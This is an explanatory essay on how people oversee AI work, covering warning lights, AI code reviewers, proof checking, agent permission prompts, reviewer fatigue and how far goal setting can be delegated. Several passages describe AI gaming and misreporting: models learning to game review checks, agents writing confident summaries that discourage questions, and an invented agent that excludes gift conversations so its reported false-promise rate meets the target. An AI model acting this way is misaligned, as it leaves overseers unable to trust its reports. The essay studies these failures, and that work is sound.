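A warning can help reviewers even if it is often mistaken. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a warning light turns red for 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It marks 160 answers red, and 70 of those (44%) are wrong. Of the 840 green answers, only 30 (3.6%) are wrong. A reviewer who concentrates on the red answers has far less to read. Errors are also common among those answers, which should reduce the reviewer's tendency to miss things that rarely appear.

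The light fails when the other models make the same mistake. The errors the researchers planted may be unusually easy for those models to spot, because ChatGPT might well have answered those cases correctly on its own. Its natural errors are probably more common on cases that are hard for every model. A wrong answer with a green light could then mislead a doctor more than one with no light. The trial also didn't compare the doctors with the AI systems working alone, so we don't know whether the three models could have corrected the errors without the doctors.

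### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's. People tend to look for reasons to agree with a suggestion once they have seen it, and having their own answer gives them something to compare it with. Researchers call this and similar techniques cognitive forcing.

Earlier results favoured cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that it can reduce overreliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both laypeople and doctors deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect on doctors was particularly strong when the AI also explained its answer.

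The method did not help in a trial published in November 2026. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half answered before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise, while the other half saw the AI's answer first.

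The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate, but they had set its answers so that it got 90% of the first ten sounds right, then 60%, 50% and finally none. For the last ten sounds, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further clue that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81.5% on the first ten sounds to 58.3% on the last ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so participants caught 58.3% of its errors in that set. Those who saw the AI's answer first caught 64.6%, while those who answered first caught 52.1%, barely better than guessing between two options.

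The people who answered first stayed about as accurate at hearing heart murmurs in their initial answers throughout. Once the AI deteriorated, they gave up enough right answers that their final accuracy fell below their initial accuracy. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

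These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. The AI in the heart-sound trial gave a one-word answer, while the doctors in the Columbia study deferred most when they saw an explanation first. Answering first may protect people from a persuasive argument but not from an impressive accuracy figure. People can also defer less without becoming more accurate. On the first ten heart sounds, participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI every time.

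Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a similar problem among several hundred radiologists. On average, those with an AI tool did about as well as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. They gave its prediction too little weight and didn't account for having often looked at the same information as the AI. Recording an answer before seeing the AI's prediction doesn't correct either mistake.

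It does leave a record that an employer can use. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The share of cases on which they disagree is

$$0.8(1-a) + 0.2a = 0.8 - 0.6a$$

The doctor and the AI disagree on 26% of cases when the AI is 90% accurate and on 50% when it is 50% accurate. A hospital that recorded doctors' first answers could detect a change of this size within a hundred cases, even if no individual doctor noticed it. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better able than busy doctors to detect malfunctions at scale.

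This method takes time because people have to work out every answer themselves, including the many that the AI gets right. That makes it hard to justify when people use the AI to save work. It is better suited to occasional use, for example on a random tenth of cases.

### AI critics

A critic is an AI system that looks for faults in another system's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to write comments on AI-written code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics found more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

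The AI critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* counts this as the team failing to outperform the AI, which is fair if the goal is to find bugs. If false alarms cause serious problems, the contractors were still useful because they filtered out some of them.

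The method has since come into everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers need automated review because agents write more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reported that an AI reviewer checks every internal pull request at OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The reviewer worked much better when it could consult the whole codebase than when it saw only the proposed change. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

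Checking the reviewer's comments is easier for a developer than searching a good agent's code for errors, because each comment points to a particular place and about half (52.7%) lead to a change. But that figure doesn't measure the share of bugs caught, since it leaves out bugs the reviewer never commented on. OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs. This keeps developers willing to read its comments, but it also makes an absence of comments weaker evidence that the code is sound.

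Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks. At OpenAI, the same model both wrote and reviewed code, which makes shared blind spots more likely. On the known bugs that Yang and colleagues collected, adding human reviewers to a strong AI reviewer raised the share of bugs found by about ten percentage points. A company loses that gain if its developers stop checking once the AI reviewer finds no problems.

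### Proof checking

For some work, software can replace a reviewer's judgment about whether an argument is valid. People and AI systems use the programming language Lean to write mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program at Lean's core checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier results, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't, however long or persuasive it is. The reviewer doesn't have to read the proof, but still has to check that the theorem matches what its author meant.

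The same method works for software if someone can state as a theorem what the program should do. The developer at the online shop might ask an agent to prove that every cancellation request produces exactly one refund. The agent could supply a valid proof for the faulty code, because a customer who presses "cancel" twice makes two requests and gets one refund for each. The developer should have asked for a proof that every order receives at most one refund.

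Misstatements can be subtler than this. Suppose the developer writes the requirement as

$$\text{paid} - \text{refunded} \ge 0$$

and measures both amounts in whole cents, using Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). These have no negative values, so Lean defines 5,000 minus 10,000 as 0. The statement is therefore true even if a customer pays $50 and gets $100 back. It is true of every possible program. Writing the requirement as refunded ≤ paid avoids the problem.

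Reviewers can find such mistakes by testing the statement on a case it should forbid. If it permits a double refund, it is too weak. Reviewers should also check a proof's assumptions, and Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on. The first theorem would be useless if it assumed that customers never press a button twice.

This is a much smaller job than reading the code, but it needs someone who understands both the shop and the formal language. Writing a precise statement takes time, and many requirements, such as a polite tone in a message to customers, have no obvious formal version. A proof about the shop's code also doesn't rule out errors at the company that processes its payments.

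### Approving each step or intervening when needed

Developers can supervise an agent by approving each action in advance, or by letting it work and interrupting when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, moved toward the second approach as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

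Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening. The trends could also exist because users who relied on the agent less stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

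An interruption rate doesn't show whether people chose the right moments. Consider two developers who each supervise 1,000 turns, 50 of which contain a serious mistake:

| | Interrupted turns with a serious mistake | Interrupted other turns | Interruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 45 of 50 | 45 of 950 | 9% |
| Second developer | 5 of 50 | 85 of 950 | 9% |

To tell them apart, researchers would have to judge all the turns independently, including those nobody interrupted. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Claude sorted these reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

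Results can improve as people intervene less often. Among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Having people approve every step worked badly in a direct test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

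The automatic check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of them. Adding a person to the check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in a test environment, and developers protecting their own database might check more carefully. But people also seem to check lightly in ordinary use. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and 62% have at some point switched off at least some of them. The 97% could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless. The experiment is more worrying because the command was plainly dangerous, but it doesn't show how often the automatic check blocks safe commands, which is the main drawback of using one.

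Anthropic made the automatic check the default for many users in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People seem more willing to object to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections reflect preferences rather than errors, but a plan gives the developer enough context to disagree.

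### The proposals of Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill needed to supervise them. They add that poor supervision can make later systems worse. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage questions.

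Their paper collects proposals for the companies that build agents and the organizations that use them. It is a position paper, and the evidence for its proposals is uneven:

| Approach | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the reviewer down | Record an answer first; ask what evidence would change the reviewer's mind | Mixed for answering first |
| Choose what people review | Set limits within which the agent acts freely; review related changes together; automate routine checks | Strong result for automatic checks on dangerous commands |
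| Monitor the reviewing | Track review times and objections; plant known errors | Planted errors reveal misses; effect on later checking unclear |
| Train reviewers | Practise without AI; learn which errors to expect | Trained doctors still did worse with flawed advice than with good advice |
| Limit fatigue | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | Positive result in a flight simulator |
| Change the job | Keep reviewers independent of those who benefit from approval; drop output targets | Rewards combined with feedback helped on puzzles |

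Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy followed up the 1993 study of complacency with a flight simulator experiment in 1996. Volunteers who took over the engine gauges from the automatic system for ten minutes noticed more of its failures afterwards. A software team could copy this by having reviewers regularly write a change themselves.

Mitchell and colleagues present two of the monitoring ideas as new but test neither. One is to track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. The other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires.

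Planting errors is the most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate, but a precise estimate takes many of them. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten has a true catch rate between about 44% and 97%, with 95% confidence. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Someone also has to make sure the planted errors never reach customers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score better on the measure. For example, a reviewer whose employer tracks review times can leave the page open longer.

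### How to spend one reviewer's hour

No reviewer can apply all of this to everything. *RADAR at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% while reviewers' capacity stayed flat. Meta responded by approving low-risk changes automatically and sending high-risk ones to people. The researchers interviewed by Wharton Human AI Research recommend something similar when the AI is confident.

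Suppose a reviewer at the online shop has 60 minutes and the agents have produced 68 changes. Multiplying the error rate, the catch rate and the harm per error, as before, and then dividing by the minutes per check gives the harm prevented per minute:

| Change | Number | Error rate | Harm per error | Catch rate | Minutes per check | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 2 | 5% | $10,000 | 50% | 15 | $16.67 |
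| Warehouse messages | 6 | 10% | $1,000 | 60% | 10 | $6.00 |
| Page layout | 20 | 5% | $200 | 70% | 4 | $1.75 |
| Product descriptions | 40 | 1% | $50 | 80% | 2 | $0.20 |

The reviewer should check the payment changes first, even though errors are twice as common in the warehouse messages and the reviewer is worse at catching payment errors. Checking both payment changes takes 30 minutes and prevents $500 of harm on average. Spending the other 30 minutes on three warehouse changes prevents another $180, for a total of $680. Giving each kind of change 15 minutes would prevent only about $370.

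But a reviewer who never looks at layouts or descriptions won't notice if the agents get worse at them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price that experts audit random samples of a medical AI's work over time. The shop could do the same by replacing one warehouse check with checks of one random layout change and three random descriptions. The hour would then prevent about $628 of harm, roughly $52 less than before. Over 20 working days, the reviewer would check 60 descriptions. They would expect to find an error in about half of all months if the error rate were 1%, and about five errors a month if it rose to 10%.

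A warning light can affect which changes the reviewer should check first. If the light from the earlier example marks a warehouse change red, the chance of an error rises from 10% to 44%. Checking that change then prevents about $26 of harm per minute, so it should come before the payment changes. A green light lowers the harm prevented to about $2 per minute. With six warehouse changes, the reviewer can expect about one red light. Checking the red warehouse change, a green one, both payment changes and the random sample still takes an hour and prevents about $790 of harm.

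The shop would have to estimate these error and catch rates from its own records and planted errors, and the ranking could change if the estimates are wrong. The calculation also leaves out correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong, and assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert for the whole hour. Anthropic's testers did not, so it makes sense to check the most valuable changes first. For payments, the reviewer could also spend part of the 15 minutes writing a test that presses "cancel" twice, which the software can then repeat on every later change.

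## How much of goal setting can be handed to AI?

AI systems can now choose experiments more efficiently than experts once someone has decided what the experiments are for. People still make most decisions about purpose, and there is little evidence on how well AI would make them. Goal setting includes choosing experiments as well as deciding their purpose, so we can describe it more clearly as four acts: choosing what is worth doing, stating what counts as success, choosing which approach to try, and revising the aim when results come in.

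### The four acts in one project

Suppose the online shop has a chatbot that answers customers' questions, and a researcher has a month to improve it. She could make it faster, or stop it from promising refunds that the shop doesn't give. She decides that the false promises are more worth fixing, because they cost the shop money, while a slow answer keeps a customer waiting a few seconds.

She needs a measure of success. The chatbot makes false promises in 40 of every 1,000 conversations about refunds, and she wants fewer than 10. It must also still answer at least 90% of refund questions, because otherwise a chatbot that refused to discuss refunds would count as a complete success.

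She then chooses which approach to try. She could retrain the chatbot on past conversations, have a second model check its replies, or make the chatbot look up the shop's refund policy before it answers. The policy lookup would take only a day to build, so she tries that first.

False promises fall to 25 in 1,000, which misses the target. She reads those 25 conversations and finds that 20 are about people returning gifts they had received, which the shop has no policy on. Even a better chatbot couldn't quote a policy that doesn't exist, so she revises the aim. The shop first has to decide what it owes people who return gifts.

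An agent could help with any of these decisions, but some are much easier to judge afterward than others. The researcher learned within days that looking up the policy wasn't enough, but she may never find out whether a faster chatbot would have been worth more to the shop, because she didn't build one. This is probably why researchers have better evidence about how well AI chooses experiments than about how well it chooses projects.

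### OpenAI's two reports on its own research

OpenAI published two accounts in 2026 of how its researchers divide their work with coding agents. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Someone still has to define those tasks, and according to the company, people also set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

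OpenAI also used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort the agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text a language model produces. The decision to work on false promises fits in one sentence, while the code that looks up the policy might run to hundreds of lines. If an agent had done both, planning would still have been a tiny share of its output. Counting decisions would be a better measure.

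According to the September report, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks over the preceding six months that would take a person four to eight hours. But a researcher might intervene to correct the aim or to fix a broken tool, so the figure shows that people stayed involved, but not how often they corrected the aim.

The second account, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November and estimated how often agents succeed unaided. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rates varied widely by kind of work. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from the technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*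 (2026):

| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs finished models | 25% |

Across broader categories, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

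None of these categories exactly matches one of the four acts. Building environments comes closest to stating what counts as success, because an environment includes both the tasks a model attempts and the method for scoring them. The 29% might mean that agents choose poor measures of success, or equally that the code is hard to write.

Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out, so part of the improvement since March may come from better delegation. Suppose half the tasks a researcher gives agents are monitoring and the other half are writing the software that runs finished models. At the rates above, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If she later raises the share of monitoring to three-quarters, their success rate rises to about 66%, even though the agents are no better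 than before.

### Who had the ideas

For the November report, OpenAI also interviewed staff about where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large collection of data. According to iXBT, staff who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas in their areas, although models had helped carry them out. Pretraining specialists said they had developed some solutions jointly with Codex, and one said that it had suggested important ideas.

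Staff also thought they were still better than AI at picking promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining specialist believed they knew better than AI which ideas deserved attention but had "no confidence" that this would last, The Rundown AI reports.

These opinions are consistent with how much the staff value the agents. In a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organization, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep the best coding agents for three months. A team can need only a few good ideas and still have months of work on each.

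OpenAI sells the agents whose progress it reports, and it chose the measures. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. The company also has reasons to emphasize human control. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the September report appeared at the same time as a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who warned of the dangers of faster AI progress and called for a slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The interviews have a different weakness, since people may overrate their own judgement or remember their own contributions best.

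Pachocki had made a similar distinction in March. He said that over a weekend AI could run experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but he wouldn't yet let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He expected AI to eventually do the work of a whole research laboratory, with people still in charge and setting the goals.

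If people do keep the goals, goal setting will take up more of their time. Suppose a project takes ten days, one for deciding what to do and nine for doing it. If agents make the nine days' work ten times faster, the project takes

$$1 + \frac{9}{10} = 1.9 \text{ days}$$

The share of time spent on deciding has risen from 10% to 53%. Making the agents even faster can save at most another 0.9 days. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the main limit on progress.

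### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can take over one of the four acts. It compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 recruited experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the test separates the choice of an experiment from the ability to program it.

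Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. A result that cost the best expert $1,000 in computing would cost Opus 5.5 roughly $430. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the best expert attempt rather than the average. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model that matched the best expert attempts would be followed a little under four months later by one that was 2.3 times as efficient.

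TasteVal mainly measures the third act, choosing which approach to try. It also covers part of the fourth, because the model must interpret each result before choosing the next experiment. *TastyBench*, another project on measuring research judgement, calls these skills "tactical taste" and compares them to choosing how to climb a mountain. Jaffe and Sherburn set the tasks, so the model did not choose which problem to work on.

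Tactical taste is still valuable. If each of the chatbot researcher's three approaches costs $2,000 to test and only one works, a researcher who tries that one first spends $2,000, while one who tries it last spends $6,000. This is why *TastyBench* describes research taste as a multiplier on computing power.

TasteVal is harder to reconcile with the view of OpenAI's staff, who listed planning experiments among the agents' weaknesses, according to TechRadar. One reason may be that they were using different models from the one Jaffe and Sherburn tested. Another may be that a benchmark gives the experts and the AI the same written task, whereas a researcher planning an experiment at work may also know which earlier attempts failed and what colleagues need next. Experts recruited for a test don't have that advantage over the AI. TasteVal therefore supports letting AI choose experiments when the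 aim is clear and the team has told it what they already know.

### Choosing what is worth doing

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark is a smaller test of whether AI can judge which projects are worth doing. In it, a model picks the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and experienced safety researchers rated them, which produced 92 comparisons. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, matched 60% of the answers at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest, where guessing would score about 50%. With 92 comparisons, chance could move a score by about ten points in either direction.

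*TASTE* concluded that models do worse than people at this. A commenter objected that the human raters had discussed their ratings and revised them, which the models had no chance to do. The researchers confirmed this and added that the raters' agreement had been close to chance before the discussion. They thought varying how long a model reasons was a fairer way to give it more time. The objection still has some force, because in a discussion each rater also hears facts and arguments they hadn't thought of.

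The low initial agreement shows how hard goal setting is to measure. If experienced researchers can't agree on which proposal is better until they have talked, a model that chooses differently from them may not be wrong. TASTE measures whether a model's choices match researchers' preferences, and nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which were worth doing. A model that chose better than the raters would therefore lose points wherever its choices differed from theirs.

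AI can help people choose projects without making the choice for them. UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas* reports that OpenAI analysed more than 580,000 messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT and found that over two-thirds of the scientists had used it to generate or refine ideas. These scientists had applied for free access, so they were probably keener on AI than most. In a separate survey of 251 scientists, respondents estimated that coming up with ideas would have taken twice as long without AI. About 45% said having to check or correct its answers limited its usefulness.

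The research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik warned that scientists who use AI to look for ideas may crowd into popular topics. At the shop, an agent could read the complaints and suggest ten projects. The researcher would still choose among them, but she would be less likely to consider a project that wasn't on the list. She can reduce this risk by writing her own list before she reads the agent's.

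### Underspecified tasks

An underspecified task leaves out information needed to know what result is wanted. Suppose the researcher had told an agent only to stop the chatbot from making false refund promises. She would have left open whether the chatbot must keep answering refund questions, and whether a promise is false if the shop's staff usually honour it. The agent could have done exactly what she asked by making the chatbot refuse every question about refunds.

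Some of the failures reflected in the success rates above may also come from the request rather than the agent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He still estimated that agents reached 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. If he is right, clearer instructions alone would not make agents reliable on long research tasks.

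Nor can people simply write complete instructions. As described earlier, developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and refine it as they go. The researcher added the 90% condition only because she happened to imagine a chatbot that refused to answer. (Instructions also omit background facts, such as when the warehouse prints its packing lists, which the next section covers.)

Alternatively, the agent can ask for the information it needs. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested this by removing some of the necessary information from problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software problems. The agent had to notice that something was missing, ask a question that would supply it, and then use the answer. The models had trouble with the first step because they struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones.

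An invented example shows why noticing matters so much. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks, 30 of them underspecified. It succeeds on 60% of tasks when it has all the information and on 20% when something is missing, and the person answers every question correctly:

| When the agent asks | Questions | Needless questions | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| On 30 tasks picked at random | 30 | 21 | about 52 |
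| On the 30 underspecified tasks | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| On every task | 100 | 70 | 60 |

The agent that asks at random asks as many questions as the one that notices what is missing, but gets only a third of the benefit. The agent that always asks gets the full benefit, but 70 of its questions waste the person's time. A person asked that many needless questions may well start answering without thinking.

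Models have improved much since *Ambig-SWE* appeared in February 2025, so today's agents may notice more of the information missing from their instructions. Later work has focused on which questions to ask. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different types of missing information affect whether an agent completes a software task, considers which questions can be answered, and uses the results to train models to ask better questions. It studies a single round of questions, which suits requirements that people already have in mind but doesn't cover those they discover only when they see a result.

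Whether a question is worth asking depends on what a wrong guess would cost. If *p* is the chance that the agent guesses correctly, *W* the cost of a wrong guess and *q* the cost of interrupting someone, the agent should ask when

$$(1-p)\,W > q$$

Suppose fixing a chatbot that refuses to discuss refunds would cost $400, and asking the researcher a question costs $10 of her time. The agent should ask unless it is more than 97.5% sure of what she wants. It should never ask about the colour of a button that costs $5 to change, because even a certain mistake would cost less than the question.

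Interruptions may be becoming more of a burden. By October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of a typical day, and each agent may send them questions. Even so, most developers in the survey described earlier wanted agents to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

### Instructions as evidence of what people want

An agent that doesn't ask what a person wants has to infer it. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) revises OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It organizes the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI wants its models to serve what people value and to treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of it, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

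On this view, an instruction is usually the best evidence of what someone wants, but other evidence can fill in what it leaves out. Suppose the agent finds that the shop's weekly reports track how many customers the chatbot helps without involving staff. The researcher almost certainly wants the chatbot to keep answering questions, so the agent can rule out a version that refuses. The reports don't cover promises that staff usually honour, so the agent should still ask about those.

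OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The shop's problem with gifts was one such situation, since no one could have written a rule for it in advance. OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style, and is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter.

However, an agent with more freedom to interpret instructions is harder to predict. A correct inference saves the researcher from answering a question, but she may not discover a wrong one until the agent has finished. Wording the request carefully won't prevent the mistake if the agent gives the wording too little weight. The risk is greatest when the agent overrides something she clearly said rather than just filling a gap. For example, it might conclude from the complaints that customers care more about speed, and spend the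 month on that instead.

OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* rules out having models pursue the company's goal of benefiting humanity on their own initiative. Models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

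The two documents let the AI help state what counts as success, because it can supply conditions that the person would obviously accept, but they leave the choice of what is worth doing to people. Both describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and a model may not always behave that way. An agent can make its inferences easier to check by listing them with its result. The researcher can then read in a few seconds that the agent assumed the chatbot must keep answering questions.

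### Revising the aim

The fourth act has the least direct evidence and is difficult to test fairly. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes Anthropic's attempt to test it. The company picked out moments in real research sessions with Claude where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It gave the model only what had happened before the wrong turn and asked what it would do next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the researcher's next step or the model's was better.

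This test can show whether Claude would have avoided some of people's mistakes, but not whether it has better judgement overall. Suppose a researcher and an AI each make a good decision 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They are equally good, but if we look only at the decisions the researcher got wrong, the AI got 90% of them right. A fair test would also include decisions the researcher got right, since the AI might have got some of those wrong. The judge also knew only how the person's step turned out, because nobody had carried out Claude's suggestion.

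One risk of letting an agent change the aim is that it can make the aim easier to meet. The chatbot researcher looked at 25 false promises and concluded that the shop needed a policy on gifts. An agent could instead decide that a promise can't be false where there is no policy, exclude the 20 conversations about gifts and report five false promises in 1,000, which meets the target of fewer than 10. The chatbot would still promise refunds that the shop doesn't give, and a researcher who read only the final figure would think the project had succeeded.

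An agent can do most of the work of revising a goal and still leave the decision to a person. The Rundown AI describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The shop's agent could likewise sort the 25 conversations, point out that 20 are about gifts, and ask whether to carry on with the chatbot or wait for a policy. The researcher could answer in a minute, and she would know that the shop had a decision to make.

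## What context do people have that AI lacks?

People know facts about a case that nobody recorded, remember why a project looks the way it does, follow rules that nobody wrote down, and have skills they can't fully describe. They could write down most of the facts, history and rules for an AI, though they often don't think to. An AI may be able to learn the skills from examples. How much this context improves a team's results depends on whether people can tell which parts of it matter.

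### The broken-leg case

Private information means facts about a case that the person has and the AI does not. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

Broken legs are hard to add to the formula because they are so rare. A record of a few hundred evenings may not contain one, which leaves no data for estimating their effect. The observer can still predict it, because everyone knows how a broken leg changes a person's plans.

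Campagner and colleagues turn the example into a formal condition that the person must sometimes be right where the AI is wrong, both when the true answer is yes and when it is no. Such cases can be rare and still meet the condition, which doesn't ensure that people will recognize them. Meehl warned that people think they have found a broken leg too often. In a 1989 review, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula make more of its correct predictions wrong than they fix.

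Suppose the formula is right on 900 of 1,000 evenings, and the observer overrules it on 45. On five of these, the man has broken his leg. On the other 40, the observer thinks he looks tired or seems busy, which doesn't affect whether he goes. The formula is right on 36 of those 40 evenings and wrong on four. The observer therefore corrects nine predictions but replaces 36 correct ones with wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87.3%. Overruling the formula only for broken legs would have raised it to 90.5%.

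Meehl later explained that a broken leg is a good reason to overrule a formula because it is easy to establish, its effect is nearly certain, and the prediction doesn't depend on a doubtful theory. A man's tired look is a weaker reason because it meets none of these conditions.

Meehl's formula had fixed inputs, so an observer who knew about the broken leg could use that fact only by overruling the formula. A language model can take a fact like this into account once someone mentions it, so the person can supply the fact and let the AI work out what follows. This avoids some bad overrides, but only if the person thinks to mention the fact.

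### What people could write down

The online shop has examples of all four kinds of context:

| Kind of context | Example | Could the shop give it to an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded facts about a case | A customer said on the phone that the parcel is a present for tomorrow | Yes, if someone realizes it matters |
| History of a project or relationship | The team once tried holding orders back but stopped because the courier charged for late collection | Mostly, though people often record what they changed and not why |
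| Unwritten rules | Staff quietly give regular customers a refund after the deadline | Usually, but the staff may not want it in writing |
| Skill that its holder can't fully state | An experienced support worker can tell which complaints come from customers about to leave | Not as rules, but perhaps as examples |

Some of this stays unwritten for good reasons. A written rule about late refunds might lead every customer to demand one, and the manager might then have to abolish the rule. Writing down the reason for every decision would also take time, and nobody will ever need most of those reasons.

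The philosopher Michael Polanyi called the fourth kind tacit knowledge, and summed it up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". In an earlier book, he worked out the rule cyclists follow to stay upright. A rider who starts to fall steers into a curve, and for a given tilt, the curve's radius must grow with the square of the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and learning it wouldn't stop a beginner from falling off.

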